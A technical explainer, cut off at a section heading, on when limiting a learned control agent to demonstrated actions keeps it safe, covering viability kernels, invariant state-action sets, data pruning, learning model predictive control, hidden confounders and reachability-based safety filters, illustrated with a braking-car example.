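# When Restricting a Learned Agent to Demonstrated Behavior Keeps It Safe

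## What safety and staying close to demonstrations mean

Learning from demonstrations means recording what a skilled operator of a car, robot arm or other machine does in each situation and training a program to do the same. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), large-scale robot control now relies mainly on this method. The method suggests a simple safety rule, which is to let the program take only actions that occur in the recordings. If nobody in the recordings crashed, the program should not crash either.

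Restricting an agent (a program that chooses actions) to demonstrated behavior can fail when a recorded action was safe partly because of what the operator did next. A driver who lets the car roll toward a wall is safe as long as she brakes in time. An agent may copy the rolling and then brake a fifth of a second late. It hits the wall even though it only rolled and braked, as she did. To determine when the restriction keeps an agent out of trouble over a whole run, we need exact definitions of "trouble" and "demonstrated".

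### States, actions and failure

A state describes the system at one moment in enough detail to predict what would follow from any action the agent could take. The dynamics, written s′ = f(s, a), give the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. For now, we assume that the agent sees the full state and that the dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

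Trusted data are recorded states and actions from a demonstrator whose behavior the engineers accept as safe. A demonstrated pair is a state and an action that the demonstrator took in that state, as recorded in the trusted data. The failure set contains the states that the system must not enter, and the horizon is the number of steps for which it must avoid them.

Suppose a car is driving on a straight road that ends at a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall in meters and its speed v in meters per second. Its action is a braking strength b between 0 and 5 m/s². Over a short time Δt, the speed falls by bΔt and the distance by vΔt − ½bΔt². The failure set consists of the states in which the car is at the wall and still moving.

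### The viability kernel

Under full braking, the car stops from speed v in v/5 seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2·5) meters before it stops. From 10 m/s it stops in two seconds and 10 meters, and from 20 m/s it needs 40 meters. The car can avoid the wall only if v²/(2·5) is at most d.

If the car is 8 meters from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it has not crashed and nothing about it is broken, but it can no longer stop in time. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall after 1.1 seconds at about 4.5 m/s. A monitor that checked for a collision ten times a second would detect none in eleven checks in a row. A state is unviable if failure has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided.

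*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which some controller avoids the failure set for all time. A system can remain inside the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. For the car, the kernel contains every state with v² ≤ 10d. A state's margin is its distance to the kernel's edge. At 10 m/s and 12 meters from the wall, the car has 2 meters of margin along the road.

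The idea has several names. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision states", which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts to flight paths. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses "irrecoverable" and gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one meter from the curb. With the brakes assumed here, that car would need about 49 meters to stop. A viable state can still limit where the agent can go next. In the toy spaceship model of *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), the ship crashes in state 5 and can't avoid crashing once it is in state 4. In state 3 it can survive forever but can never get back to states 1 and 2.

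Engineers choose the failure set, and the dynamics then determine which other states are doomed, as *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out. Demonstrations therefore show what is safe only under the dynamics in which they were recorded. With brakes of 8 m/s², the car stops from 10 m/s in 6.25 meters, so the state at 8 meters becomes viable. A driver with those brakes could approach the wall at 10 m/s, brake 7 meters away, and stop safely every time. A car with the weaker brakes would crash if it followed the same recordings.

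### Two ways of learning from recorded data

Behavior cloning treats the recordings as examples with correct answers. Training adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible in the states where they occurred. This amounts to minimizing the average of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrated pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of recordings, but each recorded step carries a reward, and the goal is to do better than the demonstrator. The program learns a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state, and the policy favors actions with high estimates. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) explains that this approach can join the good half of one recorded run to the good half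 of another, which behavior cloning does poorly. The joined run may be one that no demonstrator ever made.

Both methods have trouble away from the data. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a policy can match the recorded actions almost perfectly and still do badly in operation if it reaches states that the demonstrations do not cover. In offline reinforcement learning, the value estimates for unrecorded actions are guesses, and a program that searches for the highest estimate tends to find overestimates. Researchers introduced most of the "stay close to the data" rules to keep these estimates reliable. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) say that their method serves this purpose and that satisfying physical safety constraints is a different one. Whether staying close to the data also makes an agent safe therefore has to be argued separately.

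### Three meanings of "close"

In the first sense, staying close to demonstrations means taking only actions within the support of the demonstrator's behavior, which is the set of actions that the demonstrator takes in a given state with more than zero probability. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small threshold instead of zero, and distinguishes this rule from a stricter one that allows only the exact actions in the dataset. Under a support rule, it doesn't matter how often the demonstrator takes an action. Suppose that 20 meters from a wall, at 10 m/s, 99 drivers in 100 brake gently, while one rolls on for another second and then brakes with full force 10 meters from the wall. An agent that always rolls on stays within the support.

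The second meaning, divergence, measures how far the agent's action probabilities lie from the demonstrator's, most often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By that measure, the agent that always rolls on is far from the drivers, and one that rolls on in 1 case out of 100 matches them. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *ReFORM*, prove that any finite cap on the KL divergence in a state keeps the agent within the support there, but that an agent within the support can have an arbitrarily large divergence. But under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, a policy can be arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's and still take actions outside the support.

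Finally, state closeness restricts which states the agent reaches, regardless of the actions it takes to get there. Hepburn and colleagues let their agent take unrecorded actions as long as the next state appears in the recordings. This needs much less data, since the recordings have to cover the states but not every combination of state and action. *Green-VLA* (2026) describes a softer version in a working robot system. The developers fitted a statistical model to the robot states in their training set. If the planned actions would bring the robot into a state that is too improbable under this model, the software recomputes them to aim for a more probable state nearby.

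Of the three, state closeness comes nearest to viability. If a demonstrator passed through a state and never failed afterwards, then under deterministic dynamics that state is viable, because repeating the demonstrator's actions from there avoids failure. But state closeness also allows states "like those visited", and a state can resemble a viable one without being viable. At 10 m/s, a car can stop if it is 10 meters from the wall but not if it is 8 meters away. If the dataset covers hundreds of meters of road, a statistical model of familiar states may give the two positions almost the same score.

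Limits on actions have a different weakness. In a viable state, at least one action will keep the agent safe, but the demonstrations may not include it. If no driver in the data braked hard, a strict support rule forbids hard braking even when nothing else would prevent a crash.

This is close to what happens with current driving models. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) took real driving scenes, inserted a pedestrian or a stopped car into the vehicle's path, 0.5 to 2 seconds ahead, and compared what six models planned with and without the obstacle. Even in the most favorable combination of model, obstacle and distance, 62% of the plans were unsafe. In most of these situations, the car could have stopped in time. An obstacle τ seconds ahead of a car at steady speed v is vτ meters away, so stopping before it takes a deceleration of v/(2τ). The test speeds went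 up to 40 km/h, or 11 m/s, and Theodoridis and colleagues put maximum braking at 8 m/s². By that arithmetic, only the faster cars with half a second of warning could not have stopped, and excluding the cases where braking could not prevent a collision barely changed the results.

The models lacked the necessary action, hard braking. The researchers tested a version of one model, ReCogDrive, that had been trained by imitation alone, drawing 32 plans from it in each of 300 hazardous scenes. Further training on those plans would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes. On the benchmark, the model's share of safe plans was half a percentage point higher than ignoring the obstacle would have given. After a short round of training on constructed examples of hard braking, it was about 41 points higher. None of these models was under a formal support limit, so the experiment does not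 test such a limit directly, but it shows that ordinary driving data can almost entirely leave out the action that an emergency calls for.

Even when the data contain the right actions, all three rules can fail if the agent applies them one step at a time. Kang and colleagues give the example of an agent with two options, both common enough in the data to pass the test. One leads to states where every available action is rare, and by then it is too late to choose the other. A recording could also end too early, with the car 12 meters from the wall at 10 m/s and the driver not yet braking. Every action in it was safe, because the driver braked fully a tenth of a second after the recording ended, 11 meters from the wall, and needed only 10 meters to stop. An agent that follows the recording to its last frame has no demonstrated action to take next.

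A state-action pair is viable if it leads into the viability kernel. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) state in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that an agent never fails if it always chooses from the complete set of viable pairs, but that the same does not hold for every subset of them. Trusted data are such a subset, and they may not form an invariant state-action set, in which every pair leads to a state that has another pair in the set.

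### Certain or probable, for a while or forever

The strongest safety guarantee is that the system never enters the failure set from any starting state of interest. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use this standard in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, assuming known deterministic dynamics. They contrast it with the more common practice of adding safety to the training objective as a soft constraint, which often works well in tests but guarantees nothing about the resulting policy.

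When chance affects the outcome, a safety guarantee must specify what its probability refers to. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) distinguishes a limit on the risk of the next step from a limit on the risk of the entire run. An agent that fails with probability 0.001 at each step, independently, gets through 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time, and at ten decisions a second 1,000 steps last under two minutes. Over an endless run, its chance of survival is zero. A probabilistic guarantee can hold forever only if the risk falls quickly enough that the chances of a first failure at step 1, step 2 and so on add up to no more than the permitted total.

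One way to do this is to bring the system to a set of states where it remains safe. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) combines a probabilistic guarantee of safely reaching such a set in finite time with a proof that the system never leaves it afterwards. Once the car has stopped short of the wall with its brakes on, it stays there, so the only risk is during the approach.

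The three kinds of closeness can give different safety guarantees. A support limit could in principle guarantee safety with certainty and indefinitely, if the agent knows the support exactly and always has a demonstrated action available. State closeness could do the same if the agent returns to recorded states, rather than only coming near them. If the agent uses a learned model of which actions or states are familiar, either guarantee becomes probabilistic. A divergence limit is inherently probabilistic. It allows a small difference from the demonstrator at each step, and these differences can add up, so it most naturally bounds the extra risk over a fixed number of steps. A divergence cap strict enough to hold in every state also keeps the agent within the support, so the support limit's guarantees apply too.

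## The exact condition under which demonstrated actions are enough

An agent that may take only demonstrated actions is safe forever if no permitted action can lead straight to a failure or to a state where the agent has no permitted action left.

Let K be the set of state-action pairs that the agent may use. A state is covered if K contains at least one pair that starts there. Massiani and colleagues call K a control constraint if every pair in K leads to a covered state. They allow K to contain only pairs that start outside the failure set, so a covered state is never a failure. A control constraint is the same thing as an invariant state-action set.

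### The proof

If K is invariant, and if the agent starts in a covered state and always takes an action that K permits, then the agent never enters the failure set. The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

At step 0 the agent is in a covered state, so it has not failed and has at least one permitted action. Suppose it is in a covered state s at step t. It takes some permitted action a, and because (s, a) belongs to K, the next state f(s, a) is also covered. By induction, the agent is in a covered state at every step, so it never fails and always has a permitted action.

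The proof holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, whether it picks at random, maximizes a reward, or tries to crash. An invariant set of states gives a weaker guarantee. Yun and colleagues call a set of states control-invariant if some policy keeps the system inside it, but other policies may still leave. For example, the braking car's viability kernel, v² ≤ 10d, is control-invariant, but a car 10 meters from the wall at 10 m/s leaves it if it rolls for another tenth of a second. Only full braking keeps the car inside, and an invariant set of state-action pairs includes that information.

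The condition is also necessary if the rule has to protect every policy from every covered start. If K is not invariant, it contains a pair that leads to a failure or to a state without a permitted action. An agent that starts with that pair has either failed or run out of permitted actions one step later. It might still save itself by improvising, but then it is no longer following the rule. (For one known policy a looser rule can be enough, because it has to exclude only the harmful actions which that policy would prefer, the "critical set" of Massiani and colleagues.)

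The largest invariant set consists of all viable pairs. Massiani and colleagues point out that removing pairs from it preserves invariance as long as every covered state keeps at least one. Invariance can break when a removal takes the last pair from a state that other pairs still lead to. Suppose K lets the car roll from 11 meters to 10 meters at 10 m/s and then brake fully until it stops. If we delete the braking pair at 10 meters, the roll remains viable, because viability only requires that a safe continuation exists, and full braking would still save the car. But invariance requires K to contain that continuation, and an agent restricted to the reduced set would reach 10 meters with no allowed action.

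### Pruning the data

Recorded pairs seldom form an invariant set as they stand. A simple procedure finds the part that does:

1. Delete every pair whose next state is a failure or has no remaining pair.
2. Repeat until a complete pass deletes nothing.

Suppose the four recorded pairs, written as arrows between states, are A→B, A→C, B→A and C→D. No pair starts at D because the log ends there, so the first pass deletes C→D. That leaves no pair starting at C, so the second pass deletes A→C. The third pass deletes nothing, because A→B and B→A each lead to a state that still has a pair. An agent that starts in A or B can alternate between them forever, but it may no longer enter C, even though no one has observed a failure there.

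The procedure always stops, because every pass except the last removes at least one pair from a finite list. It also never removes a pair that belongs to an invariant set. Each pair in such a set leads to a state that has a pair in the same set, so none of them can be the first removed, and therefore none is removed. The remaining pairs form the largest invariant set in the data, which may be empty.

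With a single log, every pair is often removed. Consider an hour of driving recorded ten times a second, 36,000 pairs, in which no state recurs exactly. The last pair leads to a state with no recorded action, so it is removed. The pair before it then leads to a state with no remaining action, so it is removed too, and so on back to the start of the hour. For any pairs to remain, the log has to return to an earlier state or end in a state where the system can safely stay. If an engineer can confirm that the system rests safely at D, she may add the pair D→D, and then all four pairs of the small example remain.

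A short horizon requires less pruning. If each pass marks all its deletions before making any of them, every pair that survives n passes has at least n recorded steps after it. If the system has to last only two steps, the agent in A may go to C and then to D, because what happens at D falls outside the horizon.

Pruning works on exact records, and the Lyapunov density models of Kang and colleagues carry the same backward reasoning over to estimated probabilities.

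### Logs that stop before the crash

A log can contain no failures and still include actions that make a crash unavoidable, so an hour of accident-free driving may have to be thrown away because of how it ends. Suppose a car rolls toward the wall at a steady 10 m/s and the log covers its path from 28 meters to 8 meters. At ten records a second, that makes 20 pairs, and no recorded state is a failure. Yet the last two pairs lead to 9 meters and 8 meters, where even full braking can't prevent the crash. The other 18 are viable, but the log doesn't show which pairs are viable and which aren't. A careful driver who began to brake 11 meters from the wall would have left exactly the same records up to that point.

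If we trust the demonstrator, we can infer that the last recorded state is viable, but the agent still has no action to copy there.

Whether demonstrated actions are enough therefore depends heavily on why a recording ended. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means that the system reached a state that ends the task, whether by success or failure. Truncation means that time ran out. The paper's example is a racing car that would crash shortly after the finish line. The crash never happens if the race terminates at the line, but it matters a great deal if only the recording stops there. OpenAI Gym, the older interface that Gymnasium replaced, did not clearly separate termination from truncation.

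Truncated runs are common in robot data. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) describes datasets of a robot hand manipulating a cube. One simulated set of expert runs holds 3,840 recordings of 15 seconds each, or 2.8 million steps, and by default no step is marked as terminal. The marks are left out because the robot can be in the same physical state at the end of one run and in the middle of another, so a mark would teach the agent that an ordinary state is final. But without marks, each recording stops at a state that isn't marked as final and has no recorded next step. Unless some state recurs exactly, pruning would delete all 2.8 million steps.

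Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, state nearly the same condition for offline reinforcement learning. They call a dataset coherent if every next state it contains, unless terminal, also appears as the starting state of a recorded action. They prove that in a deterministic system, a coherent dataset containing the start state always allows a policy that never leaves the data. They also prove that a learner can compute the value of such a policy without error, because one observation of a state-action pair is enough to determine the next state.

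Two details of this definition need tightening for safety. First, Fujimoto and colleagues remark that data collected as whole trajectories are trivially coherent, but if coherence must guarantee a next action, this is true only of runs that reach a terminal state, not of runs cut off by a time limit. Second, the definition exempts all terminal states, including crashes. This is harmless for estimating reward, since the recorded reward can reflect the crash, but a safety rule should exempt only terminal states in which the system remains safe.

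Some offline learning methods implicitly do a form of pruning. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. In the data, runs that touched lava stopped early, and the others continued to the time limit or stayed at the key. Behavior cloning failed on these data. A "pessimistic" method, which assigns low values to anything the data don't cover, reached the key even when the true rewards were replaced with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. Under pessimism, a dead end in the data has a very low value, and the value calculation passes this low value back to the state-action pairs that lead there, along the same path that pruning follows when it deletes pairs.

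Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner has only a small chance of ever leaving the data. If the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. The important requirement is that such a policy exists, meaning that a useful policy remains after undemonstrated actions are removed. They note that cloning needs a stronger condition, such as complete runs without interventions or timeouts.

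Li and colleagues also tested this on a safety benchmark. They deleted every recorded step that had incurred a safety cost, which creates new dead ends, and trained two ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. These performed comparably to the best specialized safety method for each task, and their safety costs were generally low except in tasks that involve driving in circles. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. The grid world was also a favorable case because the short runs there were the bad ones. If recordings stop as soon as the robot succeeds and nobody marks the success as terminal, the same pessimism steers the agent away from success.

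### Runs that come to rest

The simplest way to avoid recorded states with no known safe next action is to keep only runs that finish somewhere safe. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, do this for machines that repeat a task from the same starting state. Their sampled safe set is the union of all states from past runs that reached the goal. It is control-invariant because every state before the goal has a stored action that leads to the next stored state, and the goal is a resting state, where the system stays if the controller does nothing.

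Their agent uses model predictive control rather than just replaying these runs. At every step it plans a few moves ahead with a model of the dynamics, carries out the first move, and plans again. Such a plan can end just before a trap that lies beyond its horizon, so Rosolia and Borrelli require the last state of each plan to belong to the sampled safe set. After the first move, the agent can take the rest of the plan and append the action that a past run took from the final state. The result is a valid plan for the next step, so by induction the agent always has one.

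The states in the middle of a plan don't have to appear in any recording, so the agent can improve on its demonstrations. In a simulated task, a car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target as fast as possible. A brute-force search found the initial run, which took 39 steps, and the next four runs took 21, 18, 17 and 16. The agent repeatedly left the recorded path, but it always had a planned way back to it.

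In theory, a run counts only if it approaches the goal as time goes to infinity, but real recordings are finite. In another test, Rosolia and Borrelli ended a run when the remaining cost fell to 10⁻⁸. The last recorded state is then extremely close to rest but not exactly at rest, and something still has to hold the system there.

Racing cars don't stop at the finish line. *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control* (Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli, 2016) assumes that some controller can keep the car on the road after it crosses the line. This is a reasonable assumption about a race track, but laps recorded only up to the line could not establish it, however many there were. The paper excludes the car in Gymnasium's example by assumption.

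### Joining runs and averaging them

Suppose one driver goes from S through M to the goal along the left bank of a river, and another goes from T through M to the goal along the right bank. An agent starting at S may follow the first driver to M and then follow the second. This route is safe even though nobody has driven it, because what happens after M depends only on the state at M and the actions taken from there. Massiani and colleagues note that the union of two control constraints is also a control constraint, so it doesn't matter which run a state-action pair came from.

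Switching between recorded runs where they meet gives an agent more routes than were demonstrated. If two runs meet at ten places and take different paths after each, they contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes from the first meeting place to the goal. Pieces of different runs can also form a loop, and an agent that follows it forever stays safe but never reaches the goal. Rosolia and Borrelli prevent this by storing, for each recorded state, the lowest cost at which any past run reached the goal from there. They then add the cost stored for a plan's final state to the cost of the plan itself.

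Runs of a real machine rarely pass through exactly the same state, but for some systems the agent can also average the runs. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) treats linear dynamics, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state variables and the action. The limits on states and actions must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points is also permitted. Under these conditions, the convex hull of the sampled safe set, which contains all weighted averages of its states, is also control-invariant.

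The braking car meets these conditions. One driver starts 10 meters from the wall at 10 m/s, and another starts 40 meters away at 20 m/s. Both brake fully, at 5 m/s², and stop at the wall, the first after two seconds and the second after four. The average of their starting states is 15 m/s at 25 meters, a state neither driver has been in. An agent starting there can apply the average of their braking at each moment. For the first two seconds it brakes at 5 m/s², as both drivers do, which brings it to 5 m/s at 5 meters. The first car has then stopped while the second keeps braking, so the agent brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops at the wall two seconds later.

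The general proof is the same calculation with arbitrary weights. If the agent's state is x = Σλᵢxᵢ, where the xᵢ are recorded states and the weights λᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1, the agent applies u = Σλᵢuᵢ, the same average of the recorded actions. Because the dynamics are linear, the next state is Σλᵢxᵢ⁺, where xᵢ⁺ is the state that followed xᵢ in the recording. This is an average of recorded states, so it lies in the hull. The limits are convex, so both the action and the new state satisfy them.

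Averaging becomes dangerous if either condition fails. If one recorded car passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, the average path goes through the tree, because the permitted region is not convex. Nonlinear dynamics can cause a collision even when the permitted region is convex. For example, suppose a vehicle moves one meter per step in any direction, and a long wall is half a meter ahead. If it turns 90 degrees left in one run and 90 degrees right in another, the average of the two next states is its current position, which is safe, but the average of the two headings is straight ahead, into the wall.

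Engineers use the hull for nonlinear systems anyway, because it makes planning much faster. Without it, the planner has to choose which recorded state to aim for, and that choice is slow to compute. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) acknowledge that the guarantees generally don't hold for nonlinear systems with the hull. *Data-Driven Multi-Modal Learning Model Predictive Control* (2024) uses a variant that averages only over the stored states nearest to a given one. Most dynamics are close to linear over a small region, so the error should be smaller, but the proof still doesn't apply.

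### What the proof takes for granted

The induction requires every state-action pair to lead to the same next state as it did in the recording. The dynamics must therefore be deterministic and must not have changed since the recording, as they had for the car with the weaker brakes. Rosolia and Borrelli say their method loses all its guarantees under disturbances, though robust versions can restore some of them by tightening the limits in advance.

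States must also match exactly. If an agent 9.5 meters from the wall copies the full braking that a driver began at 10 meters, it hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. *BATS* (Char, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) handles inexact matches more carefully, connecting recorded runs with short new links planned with a learned model of the dynamics. Most steps in a combined route were recorded, but the links are only predicted, so a guarantee for the whole route can be no better than the model's accuracy on those links.

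The agent must start in a covered state, too. After pruning, the four-pair example offers nothing to an agent that starts in C.

The remaining assumption, that the agent observes the full state, is the easiest to violate without noticing. For example, a driver may follow a truck so closely that she has to brake as soon as its brake lights come on. The log records the gap and both speeds but not the lights, so in the same recorded state she sometimes keeps her speed and sometimes brakes. Both actions led to safe recorded states, so pruning keeps both, and the agent may choose either. It crashes if it keeps its speed while the lights are on.

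The true state consists of what the log contains plus the lights. The driver demonstrated keeping speed with the lights off and braking with the lights on. Because the log omits the lights, "keep speed" also covers keeping speed with the lights on, which she never did. Because she was careful, the log contains no bad outcome that could alert an engineer. If the lights come on in one approach out of 20 and the agent always keeps its speed, it has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 approaches without meeting the lights on.

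Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, analyze a similar case in which drones film highway traffic but don't capture the tail light of the car in front. In their simplified model, every variable is binary. The light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the drone records, and the right action depends on the light. The human driver sees the light and always scores 1. A learner that exactly reproduces the driver's action frequencies, given what the drone recorded, averages 0.5. More footage wouldn't help, because the learner already matches those frequencies.

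Missing information doesn't always matter. If a driver picks her lane according to what is on the radio, and the radio affects nothing else, a learner can ignore the radio. Zhang and colleagues give an exact test for this, using a diagram of causes and effects. Roughly, copying works if the recorded variables account for every connection between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. The tail light fails the test because it influences both what the driver does and whether doing it is safe. Even when a diagram fails this test, the frequencies in the data can sometimes make imitation possible.

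Passing the test also provides a weaker guarantee than the induction proof. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines successful imitation as an expected reward at least as high as the expert's, which an agent can achieve even if it crashes in rare cases.

An agent can sometimes infer what it can't observe. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers car horns, which a driver hears but a camera doesn't record. In one version, a combination of three other variables lets the learner reproduce the driver's decisions exactly. In another, the learner has only two variables, and every policy scores 0.5 while the driver scores 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the history of a run to infer what the expert could see. For example, a shrinking gap shows that the truck is braking, but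 later than its brake lights would. At 10 m/s, a delay of a fifth of a second uses up 2 meters.

Robotics engineers often create this mismatch on purpose. They train a "teacher" program in simulation, with access to the exact position of every object, and then train a "student" to copy it from camera images alone. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) points out that different teacher states can look identical to the student but require different actions. In that paper, a robot retrieves objects from a pile while its arm blocks the view, so the student also receives past observations and a plan computed before the robot starts to move.

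The opposite remedy is to take information away from the demonstrator. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) studies this in robot manipulation and video games, to make imitating agents work on new tasks. It could also improve safety, because the demonstrator can't rely on information missing from the log. If the driver behind the truck sees only what the log records, she can't wait for the brake lights, so she has to leave a gap that is safe whether they are on or off, which the agent can copy.

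## Using reachability analysis to look beyond the next step

Pruning gives a yes-or-no answer, and only for recorded pairs. Reachability analysis does the same backward calculation for every state and gives each one a number that measures how close the system will come to failure if the agent does its best to avoid it.

The calculation needs a function l(s), the signed distance from state s to the failure set, which is positive outside the set and negative inside. The value function V then has to satisfy

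V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) ).

The agent's closest approach to failure is the smaller of its distance from failure now and its closest approach later, and the agent picks the action that makes the later one as large as possible. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) equivalently defines V(s) as the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest l along the path from s. If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually fails, so the viability kernel is the set of states with V(s) ≥ 0. Control engineers call this method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

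### The recursion on the braking car

For the car, l is the distance d to the wall. We assume the car can drive through the wall, so d becomes negative behind it. The calculation starts with V₀ = l and applies the recursion repeatedly. After k passes, the result is the closest approach within the next k steps.

With one-second steps, a car 8 meters from the wall at 10 m/s has a V₀ of 8. One second of full braking leaves it 0.5 meters from the wall, still moving at 5 m/s, so V₁ is 0.5. Another second brings it to rest 2 meters past the wall, so V₂ is −2, and further passes change nothing. A faster car needs more passes. At 20 m/s and 35 meters, V₀ through V₄ are 35, 17.5, 5, −2.5 and −5, so the state still looks safe after two passes.

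The passes converge to V = d − v²/10, the distance left along the road after the car brakes fully to a stop. This margin is nonnegative exactly when v² ≤ 10d, which is the viability kernel found earlier.

This function satisfies the recursion. If the car brakes with strength b while it covers x meters, V falls by (1 − b/5)x. Full braking leaves V unchanged, so the best next value equals the present one. Rolling lowers V by one meter per meter of road, and braking at half strength lowers it by half a meter. V therefore also ranks the actions, which pruning can't do.

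A safety filter built on V lets any policy drive as long as V is positive and otherwise takes the action with the largest next V. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a version that checks V in the current state. With discrete time steps, this check can come too late. At 10 m/s and 10.5 meters, V is 0.5, but after the car rolls for a tenth of a second it is at 9.5 meters, where V is −0.5. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead checks the predicted next state and requires V to be above a small positive margin there.

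### Learning the value function

A computer can store V on a grid if the state has two or three variables. With 201 points per variable, the 12 state variables of a simple hopping robot would need about 4 × 10²⁷ points. For such systems, engineers train a neural network to approximate V by reinforcement learning, usually with a modified equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min( l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) ).

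The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, as Nakamura and colleagues explain. But discounting also mixes the present distance into the value, which can hide a future crash. For the car at 8 meters and 10 m/s, with one-second steps, γ = 0.8 gives V = +0.4, so the state looks safe even though the car can't avoid crashing. With γ = 0.9999, the value is −1.999, close to the true value of −2. Seo and colleagues start training their robot-arm filters at γ = 0.85 and raise it to 0.9999.

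### Data density in place of distance

An agent that has only trusted data may not know its distance to failure, but it can estimate how common each state-action pair is in the data. The Lyapunov density model of Kang and colleagues uses this density, P(s, a), in the same kind of recursion:

G(s, a) = max( −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) ).

The maximum and minimum are swapped because a large distance is good, whereas a large −log P is bad, since it means the pair is rare. If the agent takes action a in state s and then chooses as well as it can forever, G(s, a) is the largest −log P it will meet, so e^(−G) is the lowest data density on its best path. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays near a resting point. These functions are energy-like quantities that a controller can always keep from rising.

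More generally, Kang and colleagues call any continuous function G a Lyapunov density model if G is never less than −log P and every state-action pair can be followed by an action for which G is no higher. They prove that, for any density threshold c, the pairs with G(s, a) ≤ −log c form an invariant state-action set in which every pair has density at least c.

The proof starts with a pair in the set. The condition on the next action ensures that there is another pair whose G is no higher, so that pair is in the set too. The density is at least c because −log P ≤ G ≤ −log c. If the recursion's result is continuous, it is the model with the largest such sets, so it restricts the agent as little as the guarantee allows.

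How much of the high-density region the invariant set contains depends on how the demonstrator acted. In one example, a system with two state variables spirals outward unless something pushes it back. Kang and colleagues first generated data with random pushes, most of them too weak to hold the system in place. Because these weak pushes were the common ones, the invariant set for a high density was tiny. When the data came from a noisy controller that stabilizes the system, the invariant set contained most of the high-density region.

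### A dead end just beyond the horizon

A simpler rule would let the agent plan several steps ahead and require P(s, a) ≥ c at each step. Kang and colleagues show in Example 7.1 that for every planning horizon H there are data on which this rule fails, even if the planner uses the exact dynamics and density.

The agent stands at 0 on a line of whole numbers. Action a moves it by a and earns a reward of a, so moving right pays. For H = 3, the data contain these pairs:

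- One step to the left from 0, −1 and −2, and standing still at −3. Each of the four pairs has probability 1/8.
- One step to the right from 0, 1 and 2, also with probability 1/8 each.
- At 3, a hundred different actions with probability 1/800 each.

With a threshold of 1/8, three steps to the right are allowed and earn 3, while three steps to the left earn −3, so the planner moves to 1. From there, any three-step plan has to include an action at 3, and no action there is common enough to meet the threshold. The data contain only steps further right from 1, so the agent is already bound for 3, where every action has a probability of 1/800 or less. Increasing the number of actions from a hundred to a million or more would make that probability as small as one likes.

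The Lyapunov density model gives G = log 8 ≈ 2.1 for the first step to the left and log 800 ≈ 6.7 for the first step to the right. A limit of log 8 therefore allows only the step to the left. The agent can then walk to −3 and stay there forever without taking an action rarer than 1/8 and without planning more than one step ahead.

A planner with a horizon of four would have avoided this trap, but in the data for H = 4, the dead end is one step further away. Kang and colleagues note that planners of this type often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, about 1/150 of the task's length. They interpret the data as recordings of a player who, if the game is still going after H moves, tries one random action and stops recording, so this log also ends without showing a safe next action.

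### The hopper, the lunar lander and blood glucose

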